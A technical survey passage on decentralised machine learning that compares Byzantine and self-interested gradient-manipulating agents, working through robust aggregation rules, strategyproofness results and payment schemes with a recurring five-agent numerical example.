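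"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes several generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger. Loyal generals follow an agreed algorithm, while traitors "may do anything they wish". One general commands and the others are lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

Three generals can't achieve this if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who receives an order to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat by sending them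 different orders.

More generally, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. Settling for approximate agreement, such as attack times within ten minutes of one another, doesn't lower that number. Signatures that nobody can forge do help, because a general can then prove what another general told him. (They wouldn't expose a false gradient, since an agent can sign any claim it likes about its own data.)

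Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, describe the version used in machine learning. At most f of the N agents are Byzantine, and they may collude and inject false information. The number f is typically a crude upper bound, because nobody knows how many there really are. Write F_H for the average of the honest agents' local objectives. A protocol tolerates f Byzantine agents up to an error ρ if every honest agent i ends with a model xᵢ that satisfies

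F_H(xᵢ) − min F_H ≤ ρ

whichever agents are Byzantine, and whatever they do. That includes whatever they would do if they knew every honest agent's data and gradients, so researchers usually assume that Byzantine agents know everything and coordinate perfectly.

Plain averaging offers no such protection. Yang and colleagues show that one Byzantine agent that knows the sum of the others' gradients can make the average gradient equal any value. In the five-agent example, if agent 5 used a gradient of −788 in every round, the model would settle at x = 100 with shrinking steps, because the other four agents' gradients add up to 788 there. A self-interested agent 5 wouldn't want this, since its own loss at 100 is 8,100.

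### Where the two models part

| | Byzantine agents | Strategic agents |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Any, or none | Higher net utility |
| Permitted actions | Any message, and different ones to different neighbours | Scaling the true gradient up and adding zero-mean noise |
| Number | At most f | Possibly everyone |
| Whose loss counts | The honest agents' | Everyone's |
| Guarantee | Limits the damage, whatever the f agents do | Limits what one agent gains by deviating while the rest are truthful |

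The limit on the number of faulty agents is hard to defend when agents are self-interested. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, point out that every party in a system run by many independent parties may benefit from breaking the rules. In the five-agent example, all five gain by scaling up their gradients, whereas five generals can cope with only one traitor, even if they can all message one another directly.

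The strategic model does not have this limit, but its guarantee applies only when one agent deviates at a time, whereas the Byzantine guarantee covers any joint plan by up to f agents.

The best outcome also depends on whether agent 5 is Byzantine or strategic. If it is Byzantine, its loss doesn't count, and the best model is 1.5, the mean of the other four agents' preferred values. If it is strategic, it is still a member of the network with genuine data, so its loss counts and the best model is 3.2.

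| Model | Average loss, agents 1 to 4 | Average loss, all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (agent 5 excluded) | 1.25 | 15.45 |
| 3.2 (all truthful) | 4.14 | 12.56 |
| 5.14 (agent 5 triples) | 14.52 | 16.33 |

Excluding agent 5 is a complete success by the Byzantine standard, but measured by the network's own objective, it does about three quarters as much harm as letting agent 5 triple its gradients.

The split between honest and Byzantine agents also fits poorly outside machine learning. *Beyond Byzantine* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) considers company departments that overstate their needs to get bigger budgets, and so are neither obedient nor malicious. The paper proposes a fine proportional to the squared gap between a department's claim and what a later audit finds. Under the paper's approximation, doubling the rate of the fine halves the overstatement. Decentralised training has no such audit, because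 the data stay private.

### Does protection against one cover the other?

There is a simple argument that a defence against Byzantine agents is all a network needs:

1. Every action open to a strategic agent is also open to a Byzantine agent.
2. A protocol that tolerates f Byzantine agents keeps its guarantee whatever those agents do.
3. It therefore keeps its guarantee if up to f agents are strategic and the rest are truthful.

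The argument is valid, and it also covers manipulations outside Chen and Wang's action set, such as sending different parameters to different neighbours, because the Byzantine model allows any behaviour. But the guarantee concerns only the truthful agents' average loss. A protocol can meet it by discarding everything agent 5 sends, even though dividing agent 5's gradient by three would give useful information about data that no other agent has.

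The guarantee also limits the damage from manipulation without removing the motive for it. If an agent still gains a little by scaling up its gradients under the robust protocol, then every agent has a reason to do so, and the number of manipulators can easily exceed f. The argument doesn't cover that case because it treats the number of manipulators as given, whereas among self-interested agents that number depends on whether they benefit from manipulating.

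A penalty only works on an agent that cares about its net utility, so Chen and Wang exclude malicious agents from their results. They add that such an agent might collect payments from the others under their mechanism by always using very small gradients.

A single Byzantine agent can also remove the other agents' incentive to report their gradients truthfully. If a Byzantine agent 5 holds the model at 100, agent 4 can cut its loss from 9,409 to about 4,182 by tripling its gradients. The small penalty that deters agent 4 when the others are truthful is then no longer enough.

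### Agents that are hard to classify

Suppose agent 5 sends its neighbours exactly the messages that an agent with a preferred value of 10 would send if it tripled every gradient. At least three different kinds of agent could send these messages.

| Why agent 5 sends these messages | Model reached | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Its step size is three times too large by mistake | 5.14 | 1.5 |
| It triples its gradients deliberately | 5.14 | 3.2 |
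| It is truthful, and its loss really is 3(x − 10)² | 5.14 | 5.14 |

The misconfigured agent counts as Byzantine, because that model includes accidents. By the Byzantine standard the best result is 1.5, though the agent's owner, who has done nothing malicious, would presumably prefer 3.2. The truthful agent has rare data and a steep loss, and the network should let it influence the model as strongly as it does. Since the messages are identical, a defence based only on messages must treat all three agents alike. Any model it produces will be at least 1.8 away from the best one in at least one of these cases.

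The first two agents differ in how they respond to a change in incentives. If large gradients become expensive enough, the strategic agent goes back to sending its true gradient, while the misconfigured one continues as before, at least until its owner notices the charges. The truthful agent with rare data is charged too, which is a drawback of using payments at all.

Yang and colleagues describe crash faults as a much simpler threat, because a crashed agent never injects false information. The Byzantine model still covers crashes, since it allows an agent to send nothing. The harm depends on how the neighbours respond. If they notice the crash and shift agent 5's weight to their own copies, the remaining four agents settle at 1.5. If they keep reusing the last parameters agent 5 sent while their own steps shrink, averaging eventually pulls the whole network to those parameters, however bad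 they are.

A strategic agent might also go silent to save effort. Aiyer and colleagues call such behaviour "passive-aggressive" and note that if the receiver says no message came and the sender says it sent one, outsiders can't easily settle the dispute.

A spiteful competitor can count as Byzantine even though it has a clear motive. Aiyer and colleagues class an agent as Byzantine if it pursues a utility function that the designer doesn't know, and they give valuing harm to others as an example. *Byzantine Game Theory* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025), by contrast, describes a line of research in which even malicious agents have utilities, which rise when the system performs badly or when others lose. Aiyer and colleagues' rule seems more useful, because to set a penalty, a designer has to know roughly what the agent stands to gain. By that rule, the competitors from the noise game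 are strategic, because the weight κ on their own loss is known. A competitor that would accept any penalty to ruin its rivals' models is Byzantine in practice.

Strategic agents who collude can defeat a guarantee that covers only one agent's deviation at a time. Suppose the network charges an agent 6 for tripling its gradients, in the same units as its loss. Agent 1 would gain only 5.02 by tripling alone, so the charge deters it. But agent 2 also prefers a lower model, and it would gain 3.19 from agent 1's manipulation. Their combined gain of 8.20 exceeds the charge, so agent 2 can cover part of it and leave both better off. Aiyer and colleagues classify colluding agents as Byzantine, which protects the others only if there are at most f colluders.

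### Both kinds of agent in one system

Aiyer and colleagues' BAR model (Byzantine, altruistic, rational) allows for all these agents at once. Altruistic agents follow the protocol even when they would gain by breaking it, as truthful agents do here, and rational agents are those called strategic in work on gradient manipulation. The designer may assume that at most (n − 2)/3 of the n agents are Byzantine, or one in a network of five. All the others may be rational.

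A protocol can meet this standard in two ways. The stricter way is to make following the protocol exactly the best choice for every rational agent. The looser way is to let rational agents deviate, as long as the system's guarantees hold whatever deviations they choose. The looser way would suit decentralised training, where a slight exaggeration does little harm.

Each rational agent in BAR assumes that the maximum number of Byzantine agents is present and that they will act to hurt it as much as possible. The incentives therefore have to work in this worst case, whereas Chen and Wang's definition requires them to work only when everyone else is truthful.

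Aiyer and colleagues used the model to build a backup service in which members store one another's files. Their prototype backed up 100 megabytes in under four minutes and guaranteed recovery if three members failed. The service's incentives depend on catching members who cheat. A member signs a promise to store a file with a particular digital fingerprint. If it later returns different data under its signature, the two signed messages prove that it misbehaved. A false gradient leaves no such proof, so this enforcement method doesn't work for training. The model also assumes that rational agents don't collude, and it relies on a trusted authority to control who joins.

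Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, studied how much further malicious players reduce the efficiency of a system whose other players are selfish. They called this extra loss the price of malice. In their example, each player chooses whether to install antivirus software, and a virus then starts at a random player and spreads through all the unprotected neighbours it can reach.

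The five-agent example shows why it helps to measure the harm from selfishness and the harm from malice separately. When all five agents scale up their gradients equally and the steps shrink, their selfishness does not harm the final model. If one agent can then use any gradient, it can push the model as far as it likes, so the price of malice has no upper limit.

In *The Price of Malice*, the longer version of the work, Moscibroda and colleagues found that malicious players can improve overall welfare if the selfish players are very averse to risk. Frightened players install more antivirus software, which also protects their neighbours. In decentralised training, fear of malicious agents would probably make things worse, because an agent's natural response to a distorted model is to manipulate its own gradients more strongly.

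### An adversary that wants its answers accepted

BAR still needs a limit on the number of Byzantine agents. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) removes the need for an honest majority by assuming that the adversary wants to be paid, even if it may also want to corrupt the result. The intended setting is a network that anyone can join, where a program on a blockchain pays strangers to do computations that the blockchain can't handle itself.

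A data collector wants to know a number u and asks several nodes to compute it. Honest nodes return u with a random error of at most Δ in either direction. The adversary knows u exactly and controls all the other nodes, but it can't see the honest nodes' errors. The collector accepts the answers only if the highest and lowest differ by at most ηΔ, and it then uses the midpoint of those two as its estimate. Nodes get paid only if the collector accepts. Two honest answers can differ by up to 2Δ, so η is at least 2.

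The simplest case has one honest node and one adversarial node, with Δ = 1 and every honest error equally likely. Suppose η = 2 and the adversary adds or subtracts a shift z with equal probability. In one of the paper's examples, the adversary's utility is log(mean squared error) + 0.75 log(probability of acceptance).

| Shift z | Probability of acceptance | Mean squared error if accepted | Adversary's utility |
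|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | −1.099 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.58 | −0.060 |
| 2.26 | 0.37 | 2.10 | −0.004 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.65 | −0.067 |

A bigger shift does more damage when it gets through, but it gets through less often. The adversary's best choice is a shift of about 2.26, which leaves the collector with no answer 63% of the time.

The collector can do better by anticipating this. Its rule is public code, so it has to announce η first and the adversary then responds, which makes this a Stackelberg game. If the collector's utility is 25 times the probability of acceptance minus the mean squared error, its best threshold is η = 6.75. It then accepts 80.7% of the time, with a mean squared error of 10.07, and its utility rises from 7.15 to 10.1. The collector accepts more often but is less accurate, with a typical error of about 3.2, more than three times the largest error an honest node can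 make.

Classical repetition codes, which send the same task to several nodes, need honest nodes to outnumber adversarial ones. In the Game of Coding, one honest node can be enough. Adding fake nodes doesn't help the adversary, because only the highest and lowest answers matter. If the adversary supplied both, the honest answer would lie between them, and the midpoint would tend to be closer to the truth.

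Any accepted estimate is within (1 + η/2)Δ of the truth even if the adversary is fully Byzantine, since the midpoint is within ηΔ/2 of an honest answer. But a Byzantine adversary can send absurd answers every time, so that the collector never accepts anything. A strategic adversary wants to be paid, which gives it a reason to let the collector accept some answers, but only if that desire is strong enough. In another of the paper's examples, the adversary loses little when the collector rejects its answers, and the probability of acceptance at equilibrium is zero.

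Extra honest nodes can lower the collector's utility, as they did in one example. The collector sets its threshold without knowing how many nodes are honest, while the adversary knows the number and adjusts its noise accordingly.

Two follow-up papers bring the game closer to training. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues, 2026) extends the game from single numbers to vectors such as gradients, for one honest and one adversarial node. *VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to repeated gradient steps. If the collector rejects the answers in a round, the model is not updated. Early in training, the true gradient is large compared with the adversary's noise, so the collector can use a loose threshold and update the model often. As the gradient shrinks, the collector tightens the threshold, and once it can tighten no further,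 it starts reducing the step size.

They prove that the smallest expected squared gradient over T rounds falls at least as fast as (ln T)/√T, which matches ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The proof assumes the collector knows the size of the current gradient, but in practice it uses a running average of past ones. In tests on two image datasets, again with one honest and one adversarial node, this approach did better overall than any of the fixed thresholds they tried.

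These results don't cover the manipulation that benefits an agent most in decentralised SGD. VISTA's adversary optimises only for the current round, so its best noise is symmetric and doesn't push the model in any particular direction. Scaling up a gradient creates a persistent directional bias, and Akbari Nodehi and colleagues leave the study of adversaries with such a bias to future work.

The collector also requests the same gradient from every node, so a large disagreement suggests that something is wrong. In the five-agent example, however, the truthful gradients of agents 1 and 5 differ by 20 at any model they share, so a consistency check would have to allow a gap at least that large. Choosing the right threshold would require knowing how much the agents' private data differ.

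## Whether defences against Byzantine agents stop self-interested ones

Under plain averaging, an agent's influence on the model grows without limit as the agent scales up its gradient. The usual defence against Byzantine agents is robust aggregation, which combines vectors by a rule that limits the influence of outliers. The median is the simplest such rule. In the five-agent example, the median makes agent 5's exaggeration useless, but it also moves the model away from the network's optimum, even when every agent is truthful.

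### Combining gradients by a median

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the agents' numbers separately for each parameter. Suppose the network is fully connected rather than a ring, so all five agents can see one another's gradients, and they all use the median gradient instead of the mean. At x = 3.2 the median of the truthful gradients is 2.4, so x decreases until it settles at 2, where the gradients are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −16. If agent 5 triples its gradient, the −16 becomes −48 and the median is still 0.

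| Rule | Agent 5's scaling factor | Model | Average loss | Rise above 12.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 (truthful) | 3.20 | 12.56 | 0 |
| Mean | 2 | 4.33 | 13.84 | 1.28 |
| Mean | 3 | 5.14 | 16.33 | 3.77 |
| Median | Any | 2.00 | 14.00 | 1.44 |

Using the median as a defence harms the network more than agent 5 does by doubling its gradients, but less than agent 5 does by tripling them. The two harms are equal when agent 5 multiplies its gradients by about 2.07. If the agents expect a smaller factor than that, they are better off with no defence.

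The median raises agent 5's loss from 46.24 to 64 and lowers the average loss of the other four from 4.14 to 1.5. If agent 5 is the suspected Byzantine agent, the Byzantine standard counts only the other four agents' loss. The median does very well by that standard, since the lowest average loss possible for those four is 1.25.

The other agents also gain nothing by scaling their gradients. If training converges, it does so where the median gradient entry is zero for every parameter. With an odd number of agents, whether the median is zero depends only on how many entries are positive and how many are negative, and multiplying a gradient by a positive number does not change its entries' signs. This argument applies to losses of any shape but assumes exact gradients. In the noisier experiments of Chakarov and colleagues, a median reduced the effect of scaling.

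The calculation also depends on every agent seeing every gradient. On the ring, an agent could take the median of its own parameters and its two neighbours'. Without gradients, the starting values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 then become 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 after one round and stay there, so the agents never agree. Neural networks trained by He and colleagues failed in the same way. The experiment joined two tightly connected groups of agents by a single link, with no attackers and the same kind of data everywhere. When agents combined models using a trimmed mean or a geometric median, each group's average model classified over 80% of colour photographs correctly, but the average over both groups classified less than 30% correctly because the groups had settled on different models.

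### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. With one parameter, it is the ordinary median. Each vector pulls on the point with the same force, regardless of distance, and these forces cancel at the median. Scaling a gradient is useless here as well, because the model settles where the directions of the gradients cancel, whatever their lengths.

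The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can differ a lot when there are several parameters. Suppose three agents each have data about a different parameter and send the gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so a network using the coordinate-wise median learns nothing from any of them.

Without a server, Byzantine agents can send different vectors to different neighbours, so honest agents may compute different medians. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) shows that some known ways of approximating the geometric median fail in this setting. Its own method guarantees an approximation factor of 2√d for a model with d parameters, or 2,000 for a million parameters.

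### Clipping each neighbour's pull

ClippedGossip, the rule that He and colleagues designed for sparse networks, keeps the averaging step but limits how far any neighbour can move an agent. After the gradient step, agent i sets

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ [xᵢ + clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ)]

The clip function shortens any vector longer than τᵢ to length τᵢ and leaves other vectors unchanged. Neighbour j can therefore move agent i by at most wᵢⱼτᵢ in a round. Agent i ignores all its neighbours when τᵢ is zero, and the rule becomes plain averaging when τᵢ is infinite.

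A fixed clipping threshold would not stop agent 5. As the steps shrink, the agents' copies of the model get closer until every difference is below the threshold. Then no agent clips anything, and tripled gradients take the model to 5.14 as before. The threshold has to shrink along with the honest agents' disagreement. In He and colleagues' theory, the square of agent i's threshold is the weighted sum of its expected squared distances from its honest neighbours, divided by the total weight of its Byzantine neighbours. To calculate this, an agent would have to know which neighbours are honest. In their experiments, they instead set each agent's threshold from the distances to its closest neighbours.

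Their guarantee depends on two properties of the network. The first, δ_max, is the largest total weight that any honest agent gives to Byzantine neighbours. The other is the spectral gap γ of the honest agents' own network, which is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) of their mixing matrix. If δ_max is at most a constant times γ², the average squared gradient of the honest agents' objective falls to the order of

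δ_max ζ² / γ²

where ζ measures heterogeneity among the honest agents, as before.

If agent 5 is Byzantine, the honest agents form a chain of four with a spectral gap γ of about 0.18. Since δ_max is 0.3, δ_max/γ² is about 9.7, and the ring is far too sparse compared with a network in which He and colleagues describe clipping as provably robust. That network has a gap of 0.35 and 10% attackers, which gives a ratio of about 0.8.

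A better aggregation rule cannot fully make up for poor connections between agents. For example, suppose two large groups are joined by one link, and a Byzantine agent is connected to both. Everyone in group A holds 0. In the first case, everyone in group B holds 0, and the Byzantine agent pretends to be the gateway to another group that holds 1. In the second case, everyone in group B holds 1, and the invented group holds 0. Group A receives the same messages in both cases, but the correct average is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

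### Thresholds that agents can compute

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, found clipping thresholds that can be set without knowing which agents are honest. They treat decentralised training as minimising the agents' total loss subject to the constraint that neighbours' copies of the model are equal. The dual problem has a multiplier for each link, which weights the disagreement between the two agents it connects. Plain averaging adjusts these multipliers by gradient descent, and clipping limits how much each one can change in a round.

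If every link has the same threshold, clipping by itself never shifts the average, because the two ends of a link clip by the same amount. But the agents may never agree. Suppose one honest agent holds 1, all the other honest agents hold 0, and the Byzantine agents also send 0. If the Byzantine agents have more links than the lone agent has honest neighbours, the rule has to clip all of the lone agent's links to zero, and no agent's value ever changes.

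If each agent instead sets its own threshold so that it clips twice as many neighbours as it believes could be Byzantine, the honest agents converge to one value, but a biased one. In a fully connected network with 100 honest agents and 4 Byzantine ones, the bound on this bias is two thirds of the standard deviation of the honest agents' starting values. The proofs cover only averaging, without gradient steps in between.

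*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024), by Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, extends the approach to decentralised SGD. Let b be the largest weight of Byzantine neighbours around any honest agent, and μ the algebraic connectivity of the honest network, which is small when only a few links hold the network together. If 2b ≥ μ, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on every network with those values of b and μ. Their practical rule, CS₊, works when 4b < μ. In a fully connected network with equal weights, the first limit is reached when a third of all agents are Byzantine, and the second when a fifth are.

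When the weights are equal and an agent wants to tolerate one Byzantine neighbour, CS₊ sets the threshold at the second-largest difference the agent sees. Only the most distant neighbour gets clipped. The next table applies this to the five agents, fully connected, with exact gradients and shrinking steps. (One Byzantine agent in five is exactly at the limit of the guarantee.)

| Who triples | Model with the mean | Model with the median | Model with CS₊ |
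|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.20 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Agent 5 | 5.14 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Agent 4 | 3.14 | 2.00 | 2.55 |

Clipping stops agent 5 as completely as the median does, and does slightly better when everyone is truthful (1.17 instead of 1.44). But it gives agent 4, which had almost nothing to gain from exaggerating under the mean, a new reason to do so: under CS₊, tripling its gradients cuts its loss from 0.78 to 0.20. Agents 1 and 2 use their distance from agent 4 as the threshold for clipping agent 5, so when agent 4 moves further away, it also raises the limit on agent 5's influence.

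Newer methods improve on the rules but still need a well-connected network. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) lists reliance on a highly connected network as a limitation of robust methods for sparse networks. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) adds clipping to gradient tracking and has agents randomly drop links. In tests on handwritten digits, a version of this method was up to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than a trimmed mean under attacks designed to be hard to detect.

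### Why unusual honest data look like an attack

All these rules leave an error that grows with heterogeneity, and a small example shows why. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani et al., 2022) calls a rule resilient if its output is never further from the honest agents' mean than λ times the largest distance between two honest vectors. The same λ must hold whichever agents are honest. Suppose five agents, one of whom may be Byzantine, send 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the agent that sent 1 is Byzantine, the honest agents all agree and the rule must return 0. If one of the others is Byzantine instead, the honest mean is 1/4, but the rule still returns 0 because it received the same numbers. The largest distance between two honest values is then 1, so λ is at least 1/4. More generally, λ is at least f/(n − f) for f Byzantine agents among n.

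The error in this example is a fixed fraction of the honest agents' disagreement. Practical rules have larger values of λ. For five agents, one of them Byzantine, Farhadkhani and colleagues' formulas give λ ≈ 2.03 for the geometric median. For the coordinate-wise median, λ is 0.625 with one parameter and rises to 2.5 with sixteen or more.

Lie He and colleagues tested how robust aggregation rules affect honest agents with rare data. They again used two groups joined by a single link, this time with no attackers, but one group had images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. With a geometric median or a trimmed mean, the first group's model reached only 50% accuracy, because the agent at the link treated the single message from the other group as an outlier. ClippedGossip, which keeps part of an unusual message where the other rules may discard all of it, did about as well as plain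 averaging.

Robust rules can therefore do more harm than mild manipulation, as the median did in the five-agent example. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for training with a server. The attackers follow the protocol but train on wrongly labelled data, which limits how far their gradients can be from the honest average. Let δ be the fraction of attackers, A the furthest an attacker's gradient gets from the honest average, and ξ the furthest an honest gradient gets from it. The lasting error is of order δ²A² with the mean and ρ²ξ² with a robust rule, where ρ measures the rule's quality and is at least δ/(1 − 2δ) as long as that is below 1. When one agent in five is an attacker, even an ideal robust rule has a worse error bound than the mean unless A is more than about 1.7 times ξ.

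Peng and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier with ten participants, one of which had flipped labels. The mean did clearly worse than the robust rules when everyone's data came from the same distribution, but it was the best rule when each participant had images of only one digit. Scaling resembles these attacks as long as the factor is modest, but with a large enough factor the agent can make A as big as it likes. Peng and colleagues also leave the attackers' own losses out of the objective. Counting a strategic agent's loss would probably favour the mean further.

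Other researchers have tried adapting the weights to the data. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025), existing methods remove suspects and then weight everyone else equally, which can leave some kinds of data underrepresented. Their server instead chooses the weights and the model together to make the weighted loss small, with limits on each weight and on how many participants can have nonzero weight. This method performed well against malicious participants in their tests. In the five-agent example, though, if the server may exclude one agent and must weight the rest equally, it gets the smallest loss by excluding agent 5, even when agent 5 is truthful. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) still describes an error bound that depends on both heterogeneity and the share of Byzantine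 agents.

### When the truth is an agent's best vote

A rule is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. This requires more than making scaling useless, because an agent may report anything. The one-dimensional median is strategyproof when each agent has one preferred value and casts one vote. Suppose the agents prefer 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. If they vote truthfully, the median is 2. If agent 5, which prefers 10, votes 44 instead, the mean rises to 10 but the median stays at 2. If it votes below 2, the median falls further from 10.

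El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, trace this result to Hervé Moulin's 1980 work, which also covers groups of voters who collude. With an even number of voters, a rule that returns the midpoint of the two middle votes is not strategyproof. If two voters want 0 and 1, the first can vote −1 and get exactly 0. Adding a fictitious voter with a fixed vote prevents this. In several dimensions, the coordinate-wise median is still strategyproof for a single voter, but not for colluding groups.

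The geometric median is not strategyproof in two or more dimensions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule α-strategyproof if lying never shrinks the distance between the rule's output and a voter's target by more than a factor of 1 + α. In a simple example with three voters, one of them extremely far away, a voter can shrink this distance by a factor of nearly 1.15 by lying. The researchers prove that no finite α holds for the geometric median in every case.

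The worst cases arise when the other votes lie almost along a line. The same pull then moves the result a long way along the line but hardly moves it across. A voter whose target is off the line does better by voting for a point closer to it, because more of the voter's fixed pull then acts along the line. If everyone does this, the votes move even closer to the line and the incentive to misreport grows.

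With many voters, a weaker guarantee holds. If the other votes are independent draws from one smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, with a finite average length, then with high probability no voter can cut the distance between the result and its preferred point by much more than a factor of 1 + α. The value of α depends on how unevenly the result resists pulls in different directions. It is zero when resistance is equal in all directions, but at least 4.05 when the strongest resistance is 100 times the weakest, so a voter could then cut that distance to about a fifth without violating the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that voters care equally about every dimension. A network of five companies with very different data meets few of these conditions.

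### From one vote to many gradient reports

In decentralised training, agents report gradients every round instead of voting once on a final model. The median's guarantee still holds if the model has a single parameter and the losses are convex. Agent 5 can only hold the model between 1 and 2, whatever gradients it sends, and truthful gradients already give it 2.

The guarantee can fail with two parameters, because misreporting the gradient for one parameter changes the other agents' honest gradients for the second. Suppose three agents train a model with parameters x and y, using the coordinate-wise median of their gradients.

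| Agent | Loss | Loss at (4, 4) | Loss at (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (x − 10)² + 0.1(y − 4)² | 36 | 3.6 |
| B | (x − y)² + y² | 16 | 100 |
| C | (x − y)² + (y − 10)² | 36 | 0 |

Agents B and C both want x to equal y, and they outvote agent A on x. They disagree on y, so agent A's report is the median there. If everyone is truthful, the model settles at (4, 4). If agent A pretends to want y = 10, the model moves to (10, 10), because B and C's truthful reports move x to match y. Agent A loses a little on y and gains a lot on x. It could not have done this by scaling its gradient, since its true gradient for y is zero at y = 4. The lie is therefore outside the action set of Chen and Wang, but the training protocol does not prevent it.

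*Strategyproof Learning* (2021) offers some evidence from a more elaborate system, which trains a shared model along with a personal one for each user. It proves that this system is not always α-strategyproof, even approximately, and obtains a positive result only for a related, simpler problem.

Byzantine attacks can also build up over time. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that attackers who can do only limited damage in one round can coordinate across rounds and eventually make training diverge. Their remedy combines clipping with momentum, in which each agent sends a running average of its gradients. Averaging removes much of the honest noise that would otherwise hide a small, steady bias. It doesn't remove the steady differences between agents whose data differ, which can hide a self-interested agent's bias just as well.

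Strategyproofness also depends on each agent caring only about how close the result is to its own target. A competitor that wants its rivals to have worse models may still gain by lying. In SelfishAttack, the coalition ended up with better models than outsiders who used a median or a trimmed mean.

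## Payments that make truthful gradients the better choice

Robust aggregation limits how far a false gradient can move the model. A payment rule instead leaves the averaging unchanged and charges agents whose gradients look exaggerated or noisy. This works only if agents value money, or something else they can hand over, on the same scale as a better model. Choosing what to charge for is the hard part, because nobody can see the true gradients.

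### Charging for distance from the average

Dorner and colleagues study a game in which competing firms send sample averages to a server and may add noise to spoil their rivals' estimates. To discourage this, they propose that the server charge each firm C times the squared distance between its message and the average message, then divide that charge equally among the other firms, so the payments sum to zero.

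Suppose one of five firms adds noise with variance 100, and its rivals fully trust the server's average. Their expected squared error rises by 100/25 = 4. The expected squared distance from the average rises by 64 for the noisy firm's message and by 4 for each of the others, because the noise also shifts the average. The noisy firm pays a net 60C more, so adding noise stops being profitable once C exceeds 1/15. For N firms, the threshold is 1/((N − 1)² − 1). It doesn't depend on κ, the weight a firm puts on its own error, because a firm can subtract its own noise and avoid any increase in that error.

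Dorner and colleagues prove that truthfulness is then a Nash equilibrium, although other equilibria exist. The expected payment in the truthful equilibrium is zero. With more than two firms, each firm does better joining than working alone if κ exceeds N/(N − 1)², which is 5/16 for five firms.

If the firms can't pay one another, the server can instead punish a firm whose message is far from the average by sending it a noisier estimate. The first published proof of this version had a gap, which Dorner and colleagues found while using a language model to translate their results into Lean, a proof-checking language. The proof didn't account for firms that ignore the server's estimate, which lose nothing when it is noisy and so can add unlimited noise to their own messages. The corrected theorem therefore requires every firm to give the server's estimate at least some weight.

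A larger C lowers the weight required, but it also reduces accuracy for honest firms, because honest messages differ from the average too. With five firms whose own samples have an expected squared error of 100, truthful collaboration reduces the error to 20. With C = 1, the server's punishment noise raises it to 60 even when every firm is truthful.

Dorner and colleagues extend the money version to many rounds of stochastic gradient descent by applying it to the gradients in every round. They assume, among other things, a single strongly convex loss and noise levels that agents fix in advance. Under these assumptions, an agent's best noise level is at most a constant divided by C√T, where T is the number of rounds, whatever the other agents do.

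In their experiments with neural networks, too, near-zero noise was the best choice once C was large enough. On the handwriting data, C = 0.00005 was already enough to make a noise level of 9 unprofitable. Even with C four times as large, 90% of honest agents paid less than 0.006 on average, whereas that noise level added 0.042 to the loss. The tweet data needed a higher C because noise did more damage there.

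### Charging for large gradients

Chakarov and colleagues design a rule for agents whose data differ. In each round, an agent pays

C(t) × (its squared gradient norm − the average squared norm of the others' gradients)

and receives money if the result is negative. These payments also sum to zero.

In the five-agent example at x = 3.2, agent 5's true gradient is −13.6. Its square is 185, while the other agents' squared gradients average 16.6. A truthful agent 5 therefore pays 168C in every round, and agents 1 to 4 receive 12C, 39C, 56C and 63C. If agent 5 triples its gradient, it pays 1,648C.

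Chakarov and colleagues prove that a suitable C(t) makes an agent's best response δ-truthful when everyone else is truthful. The protocol is also ε-incentive compatible, with ε proportional to δ/N. If agents keep within these limits, the network's loss approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/(NT).

However, the required C(t) can be enormous. It contains a factor of √c for every remaining round, where c = 2(1 − 2ημ + η²H²), μ is the minimum curvature of the losses and H is the maximum. For the squared losses in the example, c is about 1.92 with a step size η of 0.01, so in a run of 100 rounds, C is about 10¹⁴ times as large in the first round as in the last. The bound on ε contains the same factors, and Chen and Wang point out that it grows without limit as training gets longer.

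Chakarov and colleagues also bound each agent's total payment by an amount that grows with heterogeneity and shrinks as 1/N. Their formula appears to omit a factor of 1/δ, which an honest agent's payment must contain because C(t) does. Halving δ, the size of the permitted lie, therefore doubles what a truthful agent 5 pays for having unusual data.

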